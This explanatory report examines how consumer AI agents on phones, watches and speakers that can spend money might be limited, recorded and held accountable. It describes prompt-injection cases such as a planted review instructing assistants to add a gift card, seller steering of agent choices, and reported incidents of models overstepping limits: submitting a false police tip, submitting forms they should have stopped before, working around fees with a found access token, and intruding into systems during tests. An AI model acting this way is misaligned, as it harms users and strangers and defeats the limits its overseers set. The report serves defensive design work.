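# Governing AI agents on consumer devices without a central operator: spending limits, records and accountability

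## What is an AI agent without a central operator?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as opening apps, placing orders or paying. A program that puts coffee in a basket and checks out is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a brand is not. When a company uses agents, they normally have a central operator, a department or supplier that runs them and can see, limit and stop what they do. Many agents on people's phones, watches, speakers and home computers can spend money but have no central operator, or have one that oversees only part of what they do. Governing these agents means finding other places for the spending limit, the off switch and the record of what happened.

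*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. To buy milk, an agent opens the grocery app, looks at the screen, searches and looks again, taking perhaps a dozen turns, of which only the last moves any money. The model only produces text. Conventional software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into a tap or a request and feeds the outcome back to the model. The harness can apply a fixed rule, such as asking the owner before any checkout, whereas the model's behaviour changes with whatever it has just read.

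### How an agent acts on a phone

If an app's developer has prepared for it, the agent calls a function. Android's system for this is AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks the actions the app offers, such as adding items to a shopping list, and the inputs each one takes. Android indexes these actions, and the agent searches the index, picks a function and fills in the inputs. The app then receives a structured request, which in this example specifies the items and the list, and runs its own code to carry it out.

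Most apps offer no such functions, so the agent operates the screen instead. It reads a screenshot, or the description of buttons and text that Android keeps for screen readers, and then taps, swipes and types much as a person would. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, announced both methods for Google's assistant Gemini and explained that functions give the app more control, while screen automation needs no work from the app's developer. Gemini uses a function-style connection where one exists and the screen otherwise.

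According to Google, Android grants permission to call another app's functions only to authorised system assistants. An agent that the owner downloads must therefore operate apps through the screen. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a phone agent they built that does this through Android's accessibility service, the interface meant for assistive tools. Google Play's rules restrict autonomous use of that service, so they distribute the agent as source code for people to install themselves.

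The route also affects how well the agent does. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 124 phone tasks, once by itself and once inside a harness that could also run device commands and call outside tools such as email. The harness raised the success rate from 62.1% to 75.0%. Most of the gain came from tasks that tools could help with, where the rate rose from 28.6% to 74.3%. On tasks confined to the screens of a single app, the harness did worse than the model alone, 63.3% against 76.7%. Shopping in an app that offers no functions is a task of this kind.

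### Where the model runs

An agent may act on a phone while its model runs somewhere else. With a cloud model, the phone sends a description or picture of the screen to a company's servers at each step and gets an action back. With an on-device model, none of this data needs to leave the phone. Mixed designs send the easy steps to a small local model and the hard ones to a large remote one.

Running an agent entirely on a phone still makes it much less capable. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 4 billion parameters on a Xiaomi 17, a current high-end phone, and tested it on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 tasks. The model ran on the phone, while the apps ran in an emulator on a PC. Their best configuration completed 37.7% of the easy tasks and 7.3% of the medium and hard ones, or 27 of the 116 tasks overall.

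The phone's AI chip could read about 900 tokens (word fragments) a second but write only about 20, so a conventional agent, which writes out its reasoning before each tap, needed 35 seconds a step. Dong and colleagues instead used ordinary code to list the possible taps, each labelled with a letter, and checked which letter the model rated most likely. In clear cases, the model didn't have to write anything. This cut a step to about 5 seconds, and success on easy tasks rose from 13.1%.

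For comparison, Ying and colleagues report that their agent, which uses Google's cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 86.5% on the same 116 tasks. The two test set-ups differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using a cloud model instead of one on the phone, but it is probably too wide for the set-ups alone to explain. The cloud-based agent is less private because it sends screenshots and page descriptions to the model's provider.

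A good home computer falls somewhere in between. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% on MobileWorld, a different phone benchmark with longer tasks that span several apps. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 14 gigabytes, which is too much for most phones but can fit on a computer with a large graphics card.

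All of these percentages may be unreliable forecasts of how agents perform in daily life. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that one model scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on its developers' own strict test, which used real phones and Chinese apps. The two tests differ in both tasks and devices, but using a household's grocery app is more like the second test than the first.

Smaller devices mostly rely on other machines for reasoning, so the device that receives a request is often not the one that decides how to act on it. In *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, Rüb and Gerhards (2026) classify devices by memory. A hub with gigabytes of memory can host a small language model, while a microcontroller with under half a megabyte has to send any real reasoning to the cloud. Their argument is about design and isn't backed by measurements, and many watches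 and speakers fall between the two classes.

### From one console to none

Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for when a company governs every agent in a system and can act on all of them without asking anyone. Such a company can have an administrator set permissions from one console, pay from one account, and check one log when something goes wrong. The people responsible for risk and compliance must first approve any new agent. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers approve their own agents, whether they have accepted the risk or never considered it.

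A household's agents may come from a phone maker, a speaker maker and an open-source project. They may pay with two adults' cards and keep separate logs, or none. But the lack of a central operator is a matter of degree. The four cases below range from an agent with a fairly strong operator to one whose only operator is its owner.

| Agent | Who can see its actions | Who can set limits | Who can stop it | Who keeps records |
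|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant run by the phone's platform (Gemini on Android) | The user, live; Google, depending on account settings | Google, on apps and number of tasks; the user, through permissions | The user; Google, by withdrawing the feature | The phone and the user's Google account |
| Agent preinstalled by a manufacturer | The user; the manufacturer or its AI supplier, if the model runs on their servers | The manufacturer, through system software; the user, where settings allow | The user; the manufacturer or supplier, by an update or by shutting off the service | The phone; the manufacturer's or supplier's servers |
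| Self-run agent with a cloud model (OpenClaw) | The owner; the model provider, in what the agent sends it | The owner; the provider, on use of the model only | The owner; the provider, by closing the account, until the owner picks another | The owner's machine; the provider, under its own terms |
| Self-run agent with an open-weight model at home | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner's machine |

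Gemini's screen automation comes closest to a company's agent. It runs the chosen app in a virtual window, which Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) describes as closed off from the rest of the phone. The user can watch, stop the task or take over. Google chooses which apps are eligible and leaves the final step, such as placing the order, to the user. According to pre-release app text that Android Authority published, trained reviewers see screenshots from these sessions when the Keep Activity setting is on. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promised a switch for each app and a 24-hour history of which assistants used which apps.

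Google has most of the powers of a central operator and uses them selectively. The limits in Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* cap requests per day and simultaneous tasks, but not spending. The feature does not work with work, school or supervised accounts, which are the accounts that an administrator or parent oversees. Google holds the user responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

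A manufacturer that builds an agent into its phones, as ZTE did with ByteDance's agent on the Doubao phone, controls the system software. It can therefore give the agent privileges that Android withholds from downloaded apps, and it can change those privileges in an update. If the model belongs to a partner, what the two companies can see and keep depends on a contract between them, which the buyer will probably never read.

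A self-run agent is one that a person installs and runs on their own hardware, with no company supervising it. OpenClaw, the best-known example, is open-source software that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can browse, shop and send email for its owner, as the security company Palo Alto Networks noted in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. Sessions, memory and settings stay on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the chat service stores the messages, and any model provider the owner uses receives the prompts.

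OpenClaw's defaults restrict who may talk to the agent much more than what the agent may then do. On an ordinary installation, most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code and do not process the message, as OpenClaw's *Security* explains. But commands on the host computer run without any approval prompt, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends as intentional for a single trusted operator. Everyone who can message the agent shares its full authority, so in a family, a teenager on the approved list can trigger any action the cardholder can.

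The owner of a self-run agent can swap the cloud model for an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the model files so that anyone can run a copy. This removes the last outside party that could see the agent's prompts or refuse to answer them. A chat service may still carry the messages, but it doesn't control what the agent does with them. The records are whatever the owner's machine holds, and OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that any program or person with access to the transcript files can read them.

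### The three control points

Even that last agent needs a device to run on, a shop to order from and a way to pay before it can buy groceries. Each of these is a control point, a place where somebody can check an action independently of the model and refuse it.

The device's operating system is closest to the agent. It can identify which program is acting and can withhold a permission or require a fingerprint, but it may not detect that tapping a button spends $64. The app or shop has a record of the basket, the price and the delivery address, but not of what the agent bought elsewhere. The payment system records every charge to a given card at any shop, but usually only the amount and payee, not the items. People who run their own agent can rewrite any rule on their own computer, as can an attacker who takes over that computer, but neither can rewrite the rules of the shop or the bank.

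A **payment rail** is the system that moves the money, which can be a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. On a card network, the shop's request goes to the **issuer**, the bank or company that provides the customer's card or account. The issuer approves or declines each payment.

A **payment token** is a substitute for a card number. It can be restricted to one agent, shop, amount or period, so a stolen or misused token can do far less damage than a stolen card number.

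The **credential provider**, often a digital wallet, releases the token after checking that the agent has authority to use it.

The agent's side proves that authority with a **signing key**, a secret number that software uses to sign messages. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. Phones can keep the signing key in a protected chip, where ordinary software can use it but not copy it. This is called a hardware-backed key. A signature proves only that the key was used, not that the owner understood what they approved.

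For example, the owner might approve a purchase of up to $80 at one grocer. The phone then signs a statement of that approval, called a mandate. The wallet checks the signature and releases a token valid for that grocer and that amount. The grocer submits the token with the order, and the issuer approves or declines the payment. If an agent instead types a saved card number into a checkout form, it bypasses the mandate and the token, and the payment looks to the issuer like an ordinary card payment.

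### One household, three devices

Suppose a household has a phone, a watch and a kitchen speaker that share a grocery budget of $200 a month, and an agent can order through any of the three. The phone has a full screen, a wallet and a protected chip for cryptographic keys. The watch can show a line or two of text. The speaker has no screen and picks up the voice of anyone in the kitchen, including guests and children. This arrangement is plausible, since Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* announced plans to bring Gemini's newer features, including automating tasks across apps, from phones to watches, cars, glasses and laptops later in 2026.

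For now, only the family knows about the $200 budget. For it to work as a limit, some party has to store both the figure and the amount already spent that month, because three modest orders can together exceed it. If all three devices ran Gemini, Google could do this, although the limits it lists for screen automation include nothing like it. With OpenClaw, the owner could have the agent write the budget into its memory file, which is how OpenClaw suggests making a preference last. The model would read the figure at the start of a session, but nothing in the file would stop it from spending more than $200.

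## What goes wrong when such an agent can spend?

Going over the $200 limit is the easiest failure to catch, because the total shows it. Most failures leave the total looking normal. An agent can misread an instruction, buy the same thing repeatedly, obey text that an attacker planted, choose a poor product because a seller steered it, or take orders from a thief. It can also stay within the limit but buy something that is no use to the family.

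### Misread and repeated orders

Suppose a parent asks the kitchen speaker for "two of the usual coffee". The family drinks 250-gram bags, but the agent orders two one-kilogram bags for $64. The grocer is right, the price is under the $80 the owner approved, and the signature is valid. Catching the mistake requires comparing the items ordered with the parent's request, and the bank normally has neither.

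Agents make mistakes often enough that letting them spend is a risk. The phone agent that Li and colleagues tested failed a quarter of its tasks, even with its harness. Their failure categories include tapping the wrong thing, giving a tool the wrong details, stopping too early and reporting an unfinished job as finished. The tasks included phone settings, email and calendars, so the failure rate is not a rate of wrong purchases, and many failed shopping runs would probably end with nothing bought.

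Li and colleagues kept the harness fixed and tried four pairings of a planning model with a model that operates the screen. Success ranged from 56.5% to 74.8%. The owner of a self-run agent chooses the models alone, and can make the agent much less reliable just by switching models.

Even with the same model, a request that worked last week may not work today. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, a review of financial agents written for the nonprofit FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) explain that generative models sample from a range of probable outputs, so identical requests can get different answers. If an agent correctly orders "the usual coffee" for a family once, that is only weak evidence that it will get the next order right.

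A slow connection can lead an agent to buy the same thing twice. If it orders a coffee and the confirmation page fails to load, it may assume the order failed and place it again. Li and colleagues found that the remaining failures in their best set-up included timeouts and cases where the agent called a tool without checking that the phone had carried out the action. A lapse like this counted as a failed task in their tests, but at a checkout it could make the user pay twice.

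Duplicate orders are more likely when several devices can buy things. The phone and the speaker might each detect that the milk is running out and place an order that would be sensible on its own. Quick and colleagues warn that testing each component by itself may not show how agents will interact.

A runaway purchase occurs when the same fault keeps repeating. Suppose the agent keeps nappies in stock by checking a list that nobody updates. Every morning it finds no nappies on the list and orders a $38 box. A monthly limit of $200 would not block an order until the sixth box, when the agent had already spent $190. The limit caps the loss, but a control that checked the agent's earlier purchases could have flagged the second box.

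### Planted text and steered choices

A model receives both its owner's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose the agent is comparing coffees on the grocer's site, and a customer review contains an instruction for AI assistants to add a $50 gift card. If the agent complies and also buys a $16 bag of coffee, the $66 order is still from the approved shop and under the approved limit.

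OpenClaw's pairing codes keep strangers from messaging the agent, but they don't stop an attack from a page the agent opened itself. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for signed mandates, is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks. The model may still refuse to do something harmful, and Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how often phone agents refuse.

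Li and colleagues wrote 30 exploratory safety tasks and sorted them into actions the agent may complete, actions it must confirm with the user first, and actions it must never take automatically. They scored both what the agent did and what it wrote. An agent fails, for example, if it acts before the user confirms, or says it refuses and then changes something anyway. The four pairings of models refused dangerous actions between 80% and 90% of the time. On 30 tasks, that is a difference of only three tasks, and Li and colleagues describe the set as an early test of the method.

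The two pairings that refused most often also completed the fewest ordinary tasks (56.5% and 57.3%, compared with 68.7% and 74.8% for the other two). Four pairings are too few to establish a trade-off, but an owner who chooses a model because it completes more tasks may also be choosing a less cautious one.

The refusal rates cover dangerous actions in general, not just those prompted by planted text, so an owner can't use them to estimate how often an injection would succeed. Even a 90% refusal rate would be weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 88%. Repeated attempts don't weaken a bank's limit in this way, because the bank refuses every payment that exceeds it.

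Sellers can also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a test environment called ACES to measure what makes shopping agents built on leading models choose one product over another. A product's position on the page had a large effect that varied by model, and changing the agent's shopping interface did not easily remove it. Modest edits to a product's title could noticeably change how often agents chose it. So could a model update, even when the catalogue stayed the same.

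That last result means a household's agent could start buying a different brand after an update that nobody in the family noticed. The new choice would be hard to call an error because, as the study points out, shopping has no single right product. The study proposes publishing a profile of each model's habits instead of ranking models by score.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) builds such habits into a simulated market. The simulated agent gives each product a score:

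U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B

Here q is quality, p is price, and B is the sum of the agent's biases. Differences in quality and price together move the score by only about 0.15. Position on the page can add 1.30 and a badge such as "Top Pick" adds 1.2, while a "Sponsored" label subtracts 0.35. The agent then chooses at random using softmax, which makes the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its score.

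When two products are in equally good positions and one is better value by the full 0.15, the agent picks the better one about 54% of the time if neither has a badge. That falls to about 26% if the worse product has the badge.

Manipulative wording in a product's description adds 0.50 for each level of manipulation. In the least visible positions, it adds 30% of that, or 0.15, which is still as much as the whole range of quality and price.

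The weights in this simulation come from earlier studies of how AI models choose, so the results show what such biases would do to a market but aren't new evidence that agents have them. Together with the ACES experiments, though, they make it plausible that steering is routine when agents shop. A family that asks for good-value dishwasher tablets might get a $24 box with a badge instead of an equally good one for $17. Nobody would have broken a rule, and most people wouldn't investigate a $7 difference.

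### The wrong person and the wrong purpose

A thief can spend the owner's money through a stolen device even when the agent works correctly. Suppose a thief picks up the phone while it is unlocked and asks the agent to order $78 of spirits from the usual grocer, to collect in the shop. If the phone doesn't require a fingerprint or passcode before signing, the protected chip signs as it would for the owner. The bank has little reason to question the order at the time, whoever is legally liable for it.

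Malicious software on the computer that runs an agent can do more than someone who has stolen a phone. It may be able to change the agent's instructions, approve its requests and then edit the log. A control that gets its data from that computer would then be relying on information the attacker controls.

An agent can also waste money by doing exactly what its owner asked, even when no one makes a mistake or means harm. Suppose it has a standing instruction to order fresh vegetables every Saturday, and the family leaves on Friday for a two-week holiday. The agent orders the right items from the right shop at the right price, but the food rots on the doorstep. The calendar on the phone might have shown that the family would be away, but the grocer and the bank can't see that calendar.

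Rules written for an agent can leave gaps, because people list only the things they think of. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't mention submitting forms in general. The model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description that the page did not contain.

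### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Unlike a household, Anthropic ran the model itself, kept transcripts and employed people to investigate, yet it took more than two months to find the tip the model submitted on July 18. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, gives September 28 as the date of discovery, which is 72 days later. Police say they heard about the tip on October 7, but Anthropic says October 8.

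An ordinary spam filter on the police website contained the problem that the company running the agent had missed. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers searched the site's records after Anthropic contacted them and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal, but two of the others are directly relevant to spending. In one, which Fortune mentions, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. A shopping agent that fills the basket and waits for its owner's approval must likewise stop just before placing the order. If only an instruction to the model prevents it from ordering,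 it may sometimes order anyway.

In the other case, a model working on a statistics project took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. A spending agent might do the same when the wallet denies its request for a payment token, for instance by typing in a card number saved in the browser. None of Anthropic's cases involved this, but a limit that covers only one way of paying would not prevent it.

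Detection was slow in another case too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, when it was gathering records for the independent evaluator METR and came across transcripts the scan had missed.

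Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any more incidents of similar severity. The records had existed all along, but finding the right one took months and a lot of computing.

The owner of a self-run agent may also have a complete log, but probably has no routine for reading it and no second system to search it. A wrong purchase at home might still be noticed in less than 72 days, because a household makes perhaps a few dozen purchases a month, while Anthropic was looking through millions of automated test runs, many with no user watching. A purchase also leaves traces outside the agent, such as a card charge, a receipt and a delivery. The failures most likely to go unnoticed are those that cost nothing at first, such as a message to a stranger or a free trial that starts charging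 a month later.

These incidents also don't show how often self-run agents misbehave. Some of the models were working on unusual test tasks, and in the security tests they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Self-run agents differ more clearly in how people can respond to a fault. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and contacted the affected agencies. An OpenClaw owner who discovers that the agent reorders whenever a page times out can switch off only their own machine. The project's developers can publish a fix, but every other owner has to install it.

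### What a control would need to know

The table shows which of five kinds of fact help a control recognise each of the six failures. "Needed" means the control can't reliably recognise the failure without that fact, and "helps" means the fact reveals some cases. The issuer usually sees only the amount and payee, which are enough to recognise only repeated purchases, and only if the issuer compares each payment with earlier ones. Recognising four of the six failures requires the owner's instruction, which starts on the device and normally never reaches the bank.

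| Failure | Amount | Payee | Item | Instruction | Device state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Helps, if the error is large | Helps, if the shop is wrong | Needed | Needed | No help |
| Repeated or runaway purchase | Needed, with earlier payments | Needed | Helps | Helps, if it shows whether repeats are wanted | Helps, if several devices are ordering |
| Prompt injection | Helps | Needed, if the text redirects the payment | Needed | Needed, in the owner's own words | No help |
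| Choice steered by a seller | Needed, with the prices of alternatives | Helps | Needed, with the alternatives | Needed | No help |
| Stolen or compromised device | Helps, if unusual | Helps, if new | Helps, if unusual | Unreliable, since the attacker may have written it | Needed, from a source the attacker can't alter |
| Purchase within the limit but against the purpose | No help | No help | Needed, with the delivery date | Needed, with the reason behind it | No help |

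## What can the device itself enforce?

A phone's operating system can check who is making a request more easily than it can check what a purchase will cost. It is more likely to enforce an $80 limit when the agent calls a function than when the agent operates the screen.

### A function call on Android

Suppose a grocery app offers a function called placeOrder, which takes a list of items, an address and a maximum price. To order milk, Gemini picks placeOrder from Android's index and fills in two litres of milk, the home address and $10. The request goes to Android before it reaches the grocery app.

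The developer utzcoz traced the next steps through Android's source code. Android confirms the calling program's identity and applies any company policy on the phone. It then checks that the caller has permission to use that app's functions and that the requested function is switched on. If a check fails, the caller gets an error and the function doesn't run. Otherwise, Android starts the function and passes it the request with the caller's name and signing certificate, so the grocery app can recognise which agent is ordering.

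Android stores a separate permission for each pairing of agent and app, and a user's refusal overrides a permission that came with the phone. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, a reference page for developers, an app can now declare that it supports user control when an agent calls it. But if the app hasn't declared this, Android gives the calling agent "always allow" access by default, and users who object have to change the permission in the system settings.

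Few shopping apps are likely to offer such functions yet. In February 2026, McCullough listed calendars, notes and tasks as the categories where Gemini already used them. Diaz (2026) reported in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* that Google opened a preview for other developers in late October. Until an app's functions are published through Google's process, only testers the developer has listed can use them through Gemini.

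### Why taps are harder to limit

None of the checks that utzcoz lists compares a price with a limit. But a function call contains named values, so ordinary code can make that comparison. In Google's sample note-taking app, a function rejects a request that has neither a title nor content and returns an error explaining why. A grocery app could use a few similar lines to reject an order above $80 or to an unfamiliar address.

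This works only if the function has the right inputs. Google's example for a shopping list takes only the names of the items. A "repeat my last order" function might take no inputs. The shop may also add delivery and tax after the call. A safer design would have one function return a final price and another place the order at that price.

The device can check much less when an agent operates the screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the system behind Gemini's screen automation. Only preinstalled assistants can use this system. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission before the assistant can take screenshots or send taps.

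A tap reaches Android as a pair of coordinates. The same point on the screen might be "Add to basket" at one moment and "Pay $64" the next. To enforce an $80 limit, a checker would have to read the total from a screenshot, work out which button the tap will hit, and make sure nothing has changed since the screenshot was taken. Deciding when a screen has finished loading also involves guesswork. The code that utzcoz read waits two to three seconds after most actions and then assumes the screen has loaded.

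Android can more easily limit where the agent taps. In the strictest mode that utzcoz describes, the agent can open only the apps the session covers. It can never open the system app that handles permissions, so it can't approve its own requests. It also can't start a session while the phone is locked.

Google narrows the choice further with a list of eligible apps that it sends to phones from its servers. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) found 114 apps on the list for the stable version of Android 17, up from 106 two days earlier. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, which would stop Gemini from using a counterfeit grocery app. In India, the list includes the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

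### Which of Google's safeguards have shipped

Google has promised that users will choose which apps Gemini can enter, confirm its purchases and see when it is working. This task automation is still in beta, but many more people can now try it. *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced new features and devices on November 10. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that task automation was expanding to the UK, India and Japan.

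Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tested it later that month. A permission pop-up appeared for each app, and a small window showed Gemini at work. Singh and Siddiqui both found that Gemini stopped and left the payment to them. In Siddiqui's test, Gemini chose the right restaurant, dish and portion but also put a free dessert in the cart, an addition a person can catch before paying.

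The stop before payment is weaker than the permission pop-up because it depends on the assistant. In its description of Computer Control, Google says that the assistant *can* hand control to the user for a transaction, but not that Android forces it to whenever a payment screen appears. Google also warns users that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or place an order because of instructions planted in an app. Although the apps run on the phone, Google processes the contents of the virtual screen in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, so part of this apparent device control depends on a remote model.

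| Safeguard | What carries it out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each app | Android | Working in Singh's test, November 2026 |
| Switch for each app in settings | Android or the Gemini app | Google promised it for later in 2026; Singh found no setting to turn automation on |
| Stop before payment | Gemini | Working in both tests, but Google doesn't guarantee it |
| Live view of the task | Android and Gemini | Working in Singh's test |
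| System-wide signal that an agent is active (Android Halo) | Android | Promised for 2026; not out by August 31 |
| Settings page listing installed agents | Android | In a beta in August, with no agents listed |

The last two rows come from Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026). Until Halo arrives, Google relies on a notification chip that users can't dismiss while Gemini is automating an app.

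According to Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*, Google allows about 5 requests a day for free users and up to 120 for those on the most expensive plan. This limit would slow down a runaway agent, but a single request could still fill a $300 basket.

### Actions through Siri

Apple's equivalent of AppFunctions is App Intents. A developer declares an action, and if it fits one of Apple's predefined templates, called schemas, Siri can choose it in response to an ordinary request. Apple's *App schema domains* lists schemas for areas such as mail, calendars, messages and photos, but none for shopping, food delivery or payments.

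This prevents Siri from making most purchases, at least by the main route. In zulfishah's forum thread, *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, one developer reported that Apple engineers had repeatedly said Siri can act only through the schemas. An answer in another thread, *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, suggests a narrower restriction. It describes schemas as the way to let people speak naturally instead of memorising commands, so a grocery app may still be able to offer a fixed phrase.

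The developer in zulfishah's thread also proposed a workaround but had not tested it. An app could contain its own agent and let Siri message that agent through the messaging schema. Siri's safety checks would then treat "Order the usual coffee" as a message, and the purchase would happen inside the app, where only the app's own controls apply.

Those safety checks run outside the model. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, explains that each schema has a risk rating based on what its actions can do, such as delete data or send it elsewhere. When Siri picks an action, the system uses the rating and the current situation to assess the risk. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm and does not run the action if the user declines.

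The situation matters because even a harmless action can help an attacker. In Apple's example, planted text could lead the model to create a kitchen timer whose label contains further instructions, and the model would read them the next time the user asked for a list of timers.

Apple also sets a minimum unlocking rule for each schema. Developers can make the rule stricter, but an app that weakens it won't compile. Apple therefore builds more of the confirmation process into the operating system than Google does for screen automation. Google, however, lets its assistant into far more shopping apps. Neither company lets owners set a dollar limit. People in the EU may have neither system, because Cult of Mac reported that the new Siri would not launch there and Google's expansion included no EU country.

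### What a hardware-backed key can prove

A bank that receives an approval needs to know that it came from the owner's phone, not a computer imitating it. When the owner sets up a wallet app, the bank's server can send the phone a random number. The phone's protected chip creates a signing key and returns an attestation, a signed statement that includes the random number and describes the key and the device.

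On Android, this statement can show that the key is in protected hardware, which app requested the key and whether the phone started with its maker's approved software. The server checks the chain of signatures and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. It then stores the public key and accepts only approvals whose signatures match it.

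The app can also have the phone require a fresh fingerprint or passcode before using the key. This does restrict the agent, since instructions hidden in a product review can't supply the owner's fingerprint. It would also stop a thief who picks up an unlocked phone but doesn't know the passcode.

Android can limit how many times an app may use a key. A family could have a key that works for four purchases, but the chip couldn't cap the month's spending at $200, because it signs each message without interpreting the price inside.

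The chip also can't check whether the model interpreted the request correctly, so it would sign the misread coffee order like any other. Attestation covers the phone and the app that created the key, but not a cloud model or a misleading web page that the model read. If an agent on a home computer sends its orders to the phone for signing, the attestation doesn't cover that computer either.

A fingerprint also proves little about what the owner saw. Malicious code that controls the approval screen could display $16 and submit $66 for signing. In 2018, Android introduced Protected Confirmation to deal with this. The protected part of the phone displayed a short message and signed those exact words, but the feature worked only on phones whose makers had built it in.

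### Agents outside the permission system

A self-run agent can avoid most of these controls without breaking any of them. Midscene's *API reference (Android)* documents an open-source library that lets a computer operate an Android phone over its developer connection. That connection can inject taps into other apps in a way ordinary apps can't. One of the reference's examples has an agent search eBay for headphones, with the standing instruction "If a permissions dialog appears, accept it."

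That instruction is convenient for a developer testing an app, but on a phone with a wallet and a saved card, it would let the agent answer Android prompts meant for the owner. Computer Control blocks the permission screens to prevent this, but only for assistants that use it.

Owners can also replace the phone's system software. Attestation lets a bank detect this and reject the phone, though it may also lock out people who changed the software for harmless reasons. Deliberate tampering is probably a minor problem for a limit that a family has chosen for itself. A bigger problem is that a self-run agent often has all of its owner's permissions. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its host without asking, so it can edit any file its owner can, including one that contains the spending limit.

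### Watches and speakers

A kitchen speaker can't display an order or read a fingerprint, so the simplest solution is to complete the purchase on a phone. When someone asks the speaker for coffee, the agent prepares the order and sends it to the cardholder's phone. The phone shows the items and the total, and signs the payment only after the cardholder unlocks it, so a guest could start an order but not pay for it.

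Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* already gives developers three settings for App Intents actions. An action can run at any time, even on a locked device; it can require authentication; or it can require the person to unlock the device that runs it. Under the strictest setting, someone must unlock the phone before it can run an order, wherever the request came from.

A watch could handle more of the job by itself. Its screen has room for "Grocer, $64, 2 × 1 kg coffee", which would be enough to reveal the misread coffee order, but it can't fit a basket of 30 items. A sensible rule might allow small orders from familiar shops to be approved on the watch and send everything else to the phone.

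Approving orders on a phone is inconvenient when the phone is upstairs or with someone who is out. Families will be tempted to let the speaker approve small orders without a phone, and the spending limit then has to work without anyone looking at a screen. Google hasn't yet had to solve this problem for screen automation because, according to its help page, the feature is available only in the Gemini app on Android phones.

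### A spending rule outside the model

A local policy checker is a small, ordinary program that examines each action the model proposes before it happens. It fits naturally in the harness, the code that carries out those actions. Developers who follow Schmid's *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* run the harness themselves, so they could add a checker to it.

Apple already lets developers block tool calls by agents they build into their own apps. Before the agent uses a tool, Apple's software runs onToolCall, a function the developer writes. If that function returns an error, the tool doesn't run. Apple's example asks the user to confirm every order of tea, but the same function could contain a spending rule.

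Suppose the household has spent $150 of its $200 monthly budget, and the agent proposes a $64 order from the usual grocer. The checker would refuse because the order would bring the total to $214, even though the grocer is on the approved list and the order is below the $80 limit for one order. It could also ask the family about a $38 box of nappies if the agent had bought one the day before.

The checker has to set the money aside before it releases an order. Otherwise, if two $40 orders arrive together when the record shows $150 spent, the checker could approve each one for a total of $190, bringing the real total to $230. Even then, a checker on one phone can count only the orders that pass through that phone.

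A checker like this would stop overspending and many repeated orders, and it could easily flag a bag four times the usual size. It would have more trouble with requests that need interpretation, such as "something nice for Grandma". Deciding whether an order fits that request would take another model, which planted text might also mislead.

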